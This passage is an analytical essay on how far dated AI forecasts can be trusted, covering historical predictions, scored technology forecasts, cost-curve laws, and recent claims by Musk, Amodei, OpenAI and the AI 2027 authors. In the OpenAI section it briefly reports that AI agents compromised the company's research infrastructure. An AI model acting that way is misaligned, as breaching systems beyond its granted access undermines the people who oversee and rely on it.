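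Armstrong and Sotala's evidence also doesn't support their inference that recent predictions probably shared the faults of 15 that had already failed. They based it on the finding that the failed predictions clustered at the same distance into the future as the rest. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that, by any given year, the predictions that have had time to fail are mostly old ones with short timelines.

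Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three with 10-year waits, two with 20-year waits and one with a 30-year wait. The failures have shorter waits on average than the full set, even though forecasters made the same three predictions each time. If a record's failures instead have the same mix of waits as its full set, later forecasters may have given shorter waits than earlier ones, or, in a record with only 15 failures, the similarity could be chance.

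Some evidence suggests that the field's founders expected AI sooner than later forecasters did. All six pre-1980 predictions in the cleaned collection had waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But the 67 computer scientists surveyed in 1972 gave a median of about 50 years, one of the longest waits in any such survey. The early dates that people still quote came from a few unusually confident people.

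### How many times has AI been overhyped?

Muehlhauser, who traced the famous early predictions to their sources, also read several histories of AI to check whether the field has been overhyped repeatedly, as people who discount AI dates often say. He found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, in which prominent researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how badly the early dates had failed.

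In the boom of the early 1980s, companies were buying something more modest, expert systems that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One called R1 configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. Older researchers worried that the public expected too much, and in 1984 a panel of them warned of a coming "AI winter". The collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated growth in computing power.

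Muehlhauser cautions against reading much into the collection. About 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close circle of futurists who met online in the 1990s, or from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for predictions worked for an institute that a member of the futurist circle had co-founded. Searchers with other contacts might have found predictions with quite different dates.

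Muehlhauser also asked whether a careful listener in the 1960s could have known better. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to expect faster progress, but he was unmoved. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested at the same panel that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of AI that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the hype after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

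This history supports a smaller discount than the usual account of it does. One wave of forecasts that set dates too early, and that ended more than 50 years ago, does not establish a pattern. The critics who turned out to be right had specific objections to the methods of their day. A listener who doubts "AGI in two years" will learn more by looking for similarly specific objections to today's methods than by citing the 1960s.

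### Scoring forecasts of other technologies

Few AI predictions are old enough to score, so it helps to look at forecasts of technology in general.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 predictions about warfare in 2020 from writings of the 1990s, including a novel. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) looked at about 300 forecasts for the US Defense Department. Mullins, one of Fye's colleagues on that study, later scored forecasts about population, economics, energy and technology from reports published between 1964 and 2000, in *Retrospective Analysis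 of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018).

| Scored by | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Years ahead | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Eight judges' average rating was at least "good", and the innovation had arrived | 33 | 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | The technology existed somewhere in the world by 2020, with partial credit for near misses | 20 to 30 | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | The event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date | Up to 10 | 38–39% |
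| | | | 11 or more | 14% |
| Mullins | 423 | The event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date, or within the range the forecaster gave | 10 | 34% |
| | | | 11 to 20 | 33% |
| | | | More than 20 | 37% |

Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring rules. Suppose a 1995 forecast said the army would have a certain weapon in 2020, and the weapon appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count a hit, because the weapon existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count a miss, because it came 15 years early and their rule allows only seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also accepted a working prototype that had passed its tests, even if it belonged to another country.

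Mullins's hit rates barely change with the forecast period, but the scoring rule allows a 10-year forecast to miss by three years and a 30-year forecast to miss by nine. The typical error in years can therefore triple without affecting the hit rate, so similar hit rates don't show that people forecast 30 years ahead as accurately as ten. A random guess would have scored about 21% under Mullins's assumptions, so forecasters did better than chance, though not by much.

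Kahn and Wiener were far too confident about the 100 innovations they listed as very likely, since only 45 of those forecasts were right. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They were willing to bet on some of those at odds of up to five to one, which implies a chance of 83%, so they must have thought each of the 100 was more likely than that. The judges gave high marks to satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

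Forecasts about computers did better than the rest. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference, with an average score of 0.87 for sensors, communications and cyberwarfare and 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles. Albright suggests that forecasters had a trend to follow, because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. AI forecasters also have trends to follow, which is a reason to discount their forecasts less than forecasts of a new kind of aircraft.

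In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 49% of the time, while those based on expert judgment succeeded 17% of the time, no better than guessing. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one study that RAND ran in 1964, so the low success rate may reflect that study rather than experts in general. Fye and colleagues had found expert judgment better for predicting *whether* something would happen and trend extrapolation better for predicting *when*.

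Fye and colleagues' 39% is the closest thing to a hit rate for a claim like "AGI in two years". Taken at face value, it gives a roughly 39% chance that AGI will arrive within about seven months of the end of 2028, because 30% of two years is about seven months. That is probably too high, because their forecasts covered many ordinary products that engineers already knew how to build, and nobody yet knows how to build AGI.

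### Events that never came

Mullins and Fye et al. both report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This result leaves out many of the failures; otherwise it would be strong evidence against a general discount.

A forecast's timing error can be measured only if the event eventually happens. In Mullins's sample, 236 of the 423 forecasts had come true, and their errors were fairly balanced between too early and too late. The other 187 had not come true. Some of these predicted that things would stay the same, so they can't be classed as too early or too late. But if a new technology predicted for 1990 still didn't exist in 2018, the forecast was either too early or simply wrong. Including such cases tilts the record towards dates that were too early.

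Mullins analyzed 58 forecasts based on expert judgment, nearly all of them from RAND. Nineteen came true, on average about six years sooner than the experts had predicted. The other 39 had not come true. The experts needed a better sense of which technologies would work. Moving every date later would have made the forecasts that came true even less accurate, and it would not have helped with technologies that were never going to arrive.

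The same applies to a listener who is unsure whether today's methods can lead to AGI. Moving "two years" to "four years" assumes that they can, but that progress will be slower than the speaker thinks. If they can't, AGI could be decades away, so it makes more sense to assign some probability to a much later date than to add a modest delay.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

The predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, are a good test of forecasts that assume exponential progress. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for its predictions to be scored. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil judged 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, a total of 94%.

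Outsiders rated Kurzweil's predictions less favorably. In a project described in *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers rated 172 of his predictions about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, each in a different random order. Their verdicts split about evenly between right and wrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong considered that pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead.

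Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. This time Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned ratings. Slashdot gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Kurzweil's success rate fell from about half for predictions 10 years ahead to about a quarter for predictions 20 years ahead.

Some readers have suggested that most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, he was often right about what would happen, but it took twice as long as he expected. Doubling a forecast of "AGI in two years" in the same way would give four years. The comparison somewhat overstates his accuracy, because many of his predictions were that some technology would exist or become common. Such predictions usually stay true once they come true, so his score can hardly fall with time.

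Kurzweil's best-known prediction about AI, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, was not obviously too early. In the test, a machine tries to convince judges in conversation that it is human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with a language model. Judges picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Kurzweil's own bet on the question sets a harder test, with two-hour interviews. Still, someone who in 1999 doubled the time until each of his predicted dates would have moved this one to 2059.

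### Forecasts that nobody scores

Studies of forecast accuracy often leave some predictions unscored. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information". Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts, because time was limited and reliable information about the others was scarce. Nobody knows whether the unscored forecasts were better or worse than the scored ones. Albright's judges did rate all 100 of Kahn and Wiener's predictions, including the ambiguous ones, but an ambiguous prediction's score depends on how the judge reads it. A charitable judge will find some sense in which it came true, while a judge who misunderstands it will probably mark it false, because most things one could predict at random don't happen. In one RAND forecast, soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. Soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942,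 so Mullins's researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast.

Scored lists also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Every forecaster who failed to imagine such a technology was in effect too late, but that error isn't scored. Kott and Perconti call this a more serious limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts. Lists with a deadline, such as Kahn and Wiener's, also hide dates that were too late, because an innovation that arrives decades early counts as a success. The State of AI Report's predictions have the same problem with early arrivals.

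People also remember dramatic failures, such as Simon and Minsky's dates, better than ordinary forecasts, though some famous failures were too pessimistic. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees that technology forecasts generally predict advances too early, but notes that people underestimated computers and mobile phones. Ken Olsen, who ran one of the most successful computer companies of the 1970s, doubted that people would want a computer at home.

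Forecasts of a price avoid some of these problems. The price can turn out higher or lower than predicted, and anyone can see which.

### The falling cost of solar power

Solar panels are the best-documented case of experts expecting too little progress. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large economic models that researchers use to study climate policy. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and the highest was below 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

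In the average projection, the price of solar power fell by 2.6% a year, or about 23% over ten years. It actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over ten years. A government that relied on the average projection would have expected to pay nearly four times what solar power cost in 2020.

These misses were all in the same direction, and the planning fallacy would not have predicted them, because the modelers weren't planning to build anything. Many of their models also included a floor on costs or a limit on how fast solar power could spread. These assumptions sounded cautious but made the forecasts less accurate, much as Todd and Cotra erred by expecting fast AI progress to slow down.

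### Moore's law and Wright's law

A simple formula would have done better than most of the solar experts. Moore's law began as an observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling at a steady rate. In its general form, it says that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ · *e*^(−*mt*)

Here *C*₀ is the cost at the start, *t* is the number of years since then and *m* is the rate of improvement.

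Wright's law is older. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that airplanes became cheaper to build as factories made more of them. His law says that cost depends on experience, not on time:

*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ · *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is the total number of units ever produced, *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *w* measures how quickly producers learn. Every doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, for example, each doubling makes the product about 20% cheaper.

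The two laws give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially. If total production grows as *e*^(*gt*), Wright's law gives a cost that falls as *e*^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*.

Wright's law and extrapolation over time give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years, so the cost halves about every six years. If production then starts to double every year, Wright's law predicts that the cost will halve in about three years. Someone who only extended the old trend over time would still predict six years, which would be too late.

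Béla Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using data on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data available up to a given past year, then compared its predictions with actual later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law came close because production of most of the technologies grew roughly exponentially. Errors grew steadily the further ahead they forecast.

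Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) then compared the formulas with human judgment, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took experts' earlier forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies and calculated what the formulas would have forecast from the same starting years. The formulas' middle estimates were closer to the real costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. Nearly all the forecasts, including those from the formulas, still underestimated progress.

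Studies that fit curves to technologies' costs and production overrepresent the technologies that succeeded. Researchers can fit a curve only if somebody recorded the data for years, which rarely happens for a technology that fails early. A forecaster who applies the same formulas to a new invention doesn't know whether it will succeed like solar panels or fail like hibernation chambers.

AI already has long records of improvement, so it resembles the technologies in these studies more than hibernation does. Spending on AI has grown quickly. If progress depends on effort, as in Wright's law, a forecaster who extends a trend from years of lower spending will give dates that are too late. If spending growth slows, the same method will give dates that are too early.

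But both laws predict the cost of a product that people can already buy. To get a date for AGI from a trend, a forecaster must also know what level of computing power or test score would be enough, and nobody does. Fast growth reduces the effect of getting this wrong. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than a forecaster thinks. If effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, as in the corrected version of Cotra's 2020 model, AGI would arrive about three years later than forecast. At the growth rate she originally assumed, it would arrive more than five years later.

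If a forecast says AGI is two years away, arriving three years late more than doubles the wait. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, more computing power may not be enough. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs a new insight, which they can't. An insight can also come much sooner than expected. The AI researchers expected to wait about 30 years for a Millennium-type proof, but it came after 21 months.

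## How recent dated claims about AI turned out

It is too early to score a claim like "AGI in two years", but enough time has passed to check some of the many smaller dated claims people have made about AI since 2024. Company heads are often predicting when their own projects will finish, while outside forecasters are usually observers. If the planning fallacy applies here, company heads should usually give dates that are too early, and outsiders should do so less often.

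### Elon Musk's moving date

In April 2024, Elon Musk said in an interview that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Musk runs xAI, which builds AI models, but his claim covered every company's AI, so it was only partly about his own plans. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024) reports that a year earlier he had given 2029 as the date for "full" AGI, so his date had moved several years closer.

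AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running scorecard of prominent predictions, lists the 2025 claim as missed. In August 2026, Musk gave a new date, saying AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

The first claim allowed about 21 months. If the new date is right, the wait will have been about 45 months, a little over twice as long. But the two claims describe different things. "Smarter than any one human" has no agreed test, and the newer claim leaves out physical work. So we can say the first date was too early, but not by how much.

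Musk's dates for self-driving cars are a better test of the planning fallacy, because he was predicting his own engineers' work. Cheddar's *AI intelligence will be smarter than some humans within a year* mentions them as the reason he is "notoriously inaccurate" about timing. In October 2016, he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. In April 2019, he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none by the end of that year. Tesla opened its first small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car. That was 74 months after the April 2019 prediction, in which Musk had allowed at most 20 months for a million cars.

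This record is a good reason to move Musk's dates later, but it is a poor guide to how much later an AI date should be, because a company can release a chatbot that makes mistakes and improve it afterwards, while a driverless taxi isn't safe to ride in until it almost never makes a serious mistake.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within 12. The 90% prediction was therefore due by September 2025.

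AI Forecast Ledger lists this prediction as missed too, but Amodei had not specified whose code he meant. In October 2025, he said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He was about right if he meant Anthropic, but his date was too early if he meant programmers everywhere.

The 90% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean 90% of all lines of code written, or 90% of the lines a company keeps after people have checked and edited them. Neither is 90% of a programmer's work, which includes deciding what to build and finding out why it fails. Anyone who concluded from the prediction that companies would need far fewer programmers by the autumn was relying on a claim Amodei had not made.

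A grader can also judge a different claim from the one the forecaster made. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger grades this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth is strong evidence against his advice, but weaker evidence about whether software reads scans better than radiologists do, because hospitals may need more radiologists even if it does.

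By September 2026, the Ledger had settled five of its 11 predictions and counted only one as correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an outsider, had bet that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This low hit rate may not be representative, because the Ledger collects what it calls the loudest predictions and is unlikely to include people who make cautious ones.

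### OpenAI's research intern

One company did meet a goal on schedule. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes two research goals from a livestream that Altman, the head of OpenAI, hosted in October 2025: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026, and an AI researcher that could handle whole projects on its own by 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal.

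This was a true plan, since OpenAI chose the goal, controlled most of the work and had about ten months to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, a kind of obstacle that planners rarely foresee, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It still reported success on time, whereas the thesis students' record would have suggested a delay.

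OpenAI also judged its own success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that, under human direction, handles well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A stricter definition might have required the system to finish most such tasks without help.

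Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. The research division was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for each day of human work. Heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents helpful, but not that the agents meet the definition.

OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits a definition that includes human direction, but "automated" may suggest more independence. OpenAI can decide what counts as meeting its claim, whereas a student can't decide what counts as a finished thesis.

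OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is harder and will be a better test. If OpenAI publishes the criteria for success before it starts measuring, outsiders will be able to tell whether the date was too early.

### A scenario for the most likely year

The best-known dated forecast from outside the companies is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how AI might develop from 2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, previously worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI becomes good enough at programming in 2027 to greatly speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario reaches human-level AI in mid-2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by early 2028.

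AI 2027 had to follow one path, so Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the year they considered most likely. They explained this in a note added in November 2025 and said their medians were somewhat later. Epoch AI reports that Eli Lifland, one of the group, had a median of around 2031 for AGI. Readers who took the title to mean even odds of AGI by 2027 therefore misread it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each figure actually moved with how fast the scenario had predicted it would move. A score of 1 means that the figure moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

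| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's value | Rises to $500 billion by June 2025 | Rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion by October |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Growth in training computation | Continues to rise quickly | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

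OpenAI's value took about six months to rise by the amount the scenario predicted for about two months. Scores on the programming benchmark rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, after more data had come in, they raised the estimate to about 75%. The February figure would also have been 75% if they had averaged the individual predictions directly instead of averaging within categories first, and the median prediction was at 84%. They think the figure by category is the better indicator.

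The result also depends on whether progress is compared with their model or with the graph published with the scenario, which mistakenly showed AI's time horizon growing faster than the model implied. The real time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives a range of about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

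### Four revisions in under a year

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead have revised their forecasts several times since the scenario appeared. It is easy to misread these revisions because they concern different milestones:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
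- A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI so good at research that such a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

A company could reach the first milestone well before the second, because there is more to research than coding.

The first revision, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The next three revisions all moved the dates earlier.

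| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Not given |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's | Later than Kokotajlo's |
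| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also thought that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing the model Claude Opus 4.6 he thought one-year tasks would be enough. Only the first change concerned the speed of progress, since the second concerned how far AI still had to go, which nobody can measure.

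By August, the group had a second way to estimate the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, started from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift an automated coder would provide and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

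*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the amount of uplift above 1. That amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did, but a constant exaggeration would affect the estimated level of uplift more than its growth.

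The medians don't show how unsure the group was. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive by October 2070. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive by April 2030. Although they worked on the same model and read the same evidence, their medians differed by more than two years and their late dates by four decades.

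Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

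This new date is still a forecast, so it is not yet clear whether the group was wrong to adopt later dates, as it did in 2025, or wrong to abandon them afterwards. The group has moved its dates by a year or more several times, so readers should allow for another move of that size.

### The estimate that changed their minds

The largest single reason for the November revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR compared the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, using a version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration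 were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR then guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thought that other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.)

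Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which produced the fastest progress, their model had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 below 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. An argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, helps explain why the number was so unexpected. Doubling the pace of progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two:

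1. AI improves through more training computation and through better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all of the acceleration. Suppose methods used to supply half of all progress. They must then improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ + (½ × 3) = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labor.
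3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor. Cotra guesses that the total is now about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. In August, Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers about twice as fast. At his assumed growth rate, that would have risen to about 2.5 times by November. Since AI helps more with coding than with the rest of research, he presumably expected an even smaller effect on research as a whole. The model also kept the assumption from 2025 that AI would speed up research only modestly before it automated coding. If METR is right, that assumption is an obvious possible source of the model's error.

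But the gap depends on the central estimate. If progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.3, which METR considers plausible, the first step requires methods to improve 1.6 times as fast, and the second requires about 2.6 times as much labor. That is close to what Kokotajlo already expected for coding. So the same evidence could mean the model was either badly wrong or roughly right.

Other facts favor caution. METR's estimate was lower when it included other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR is also unsure how closely its index tracks ability in the wider world. It found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Cotra took no part in METR's investigation and had not seen the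 evidence that Anthropic redacted. Lifland and colleagues, who are calling for a pause in development, wrote their revision within a week and warned that it might contain errors.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date. In one, they ran their model many times and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. Half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. However, futures matching that figure were very unlikely under the model, so this forecast relies on the model in the conditions where it had just failed. When they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. Their simpler methods mostly extended recent trends at Anthropic and gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

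### Forecasts from a larger group

The AI Futures Project is a handful of people. Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, a larger sample of outsiders but not a representative one. Most came through a newsletter and posts on the social network X. About 73% reported some experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less.

The group's forecasts for Cybench, the test made from hacking competitions, were too low, apparently for two reasons. Some respondents relied on how hard the problems looked instead of extending the trend in past scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On RE-Bench, the machine-learning test, some respondents' forecasts were too high, exceeding the achievable maximum of about 1.82.

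The forecast for AI companies' revenue was too low partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. The survey put combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how much risk its models pose in several areas. Respondents gave the chance that each rating would rise during 2025, and the median answers were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting without human control and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. If the three were independent, these answers would imply only about a 12% chance of all three rising. But one capable new model can raise several ratings at once, so the respondents were less wrong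 than 12% suggests. They mainly underestimated how much AI could help people with little training in biology.

People who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected this later. Epoch AI found the two groups' predictions about equally accurate. Those who expected a later date did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

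### Comparing company heads with outsiders

The two groups made different kinds of claims, but we can compare how long some of those claims took to come true.

| Claim | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 21 months | Not by the deadline; his new date implies about 45 months |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | Up to 20 months | A small service after 74 months |
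| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | Within about 7 months at Anthropic, by his account; missed for code in general |
| OpenAI: research intern | About 10 months | On time, by OpenAI's definition |
| *AI 2027*: progress on its measures | Any period | A third longer at 75% of the predicted pace, or half as long again at 65% |
| Survey: AI companies' revenue | 12 months | Nearly double the forecast by the deadline |

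When the company heads were wrong, their dates were always too early, which fits Todd's finding that they were the only group whose dates tended to be too early. The outsiders erred in both directions. *AI 2027* was too early on benchmarks and company values and roughly right on revenue. Its creators' model was too late on how much AI would speed up research, if METR is right. Listeners therefore have better reason to assume a later date when a claim comes from a company head than when it comes from an outsider.

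The difference in the size of the errors is less certain. Musk's dates came from interviews and presentations, and people remember them because they were bold, while the survey includes every answer. The outsiders' scored forecasts also mostly concern test scores and revenue within a year or so, while Musk was predicting a machine smarter than any human. Outsiders may do just as badly on a milestone like that. The most important date in *AI 2027*, human-level AI in mid-2027, is still more than six months away.

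The groups differ more clearly in how vague their claims are. *AI 2027* contains dozens of numbers that readers can check, and checking them produced an estimate of how much to slow the scenario down. Nobody can do the same with "smarter than any one human". If Musk announces in 2027 that AI has reached that level, skeptics can disagree, and neither side will have a test to settle it. Listeners need a definition of a vague claim before they can decide how far to move its date, and the choice of definition can change the answer more than any correction for the planning fallacy.

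Company insiders may still know things that outsiders don't. In their April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo and colleagues mentioned that some researchers at AI companies kept saying AI would automate AI research sooner than the group expected, but the group gave these claims only a little weight. Seven months later, after METR had seen some of the companies' private data, the group moved its own dates earlier. Mowshowitz argues that outsiders should not have been surprised, because people with access to such data had been saying for months what it implied.

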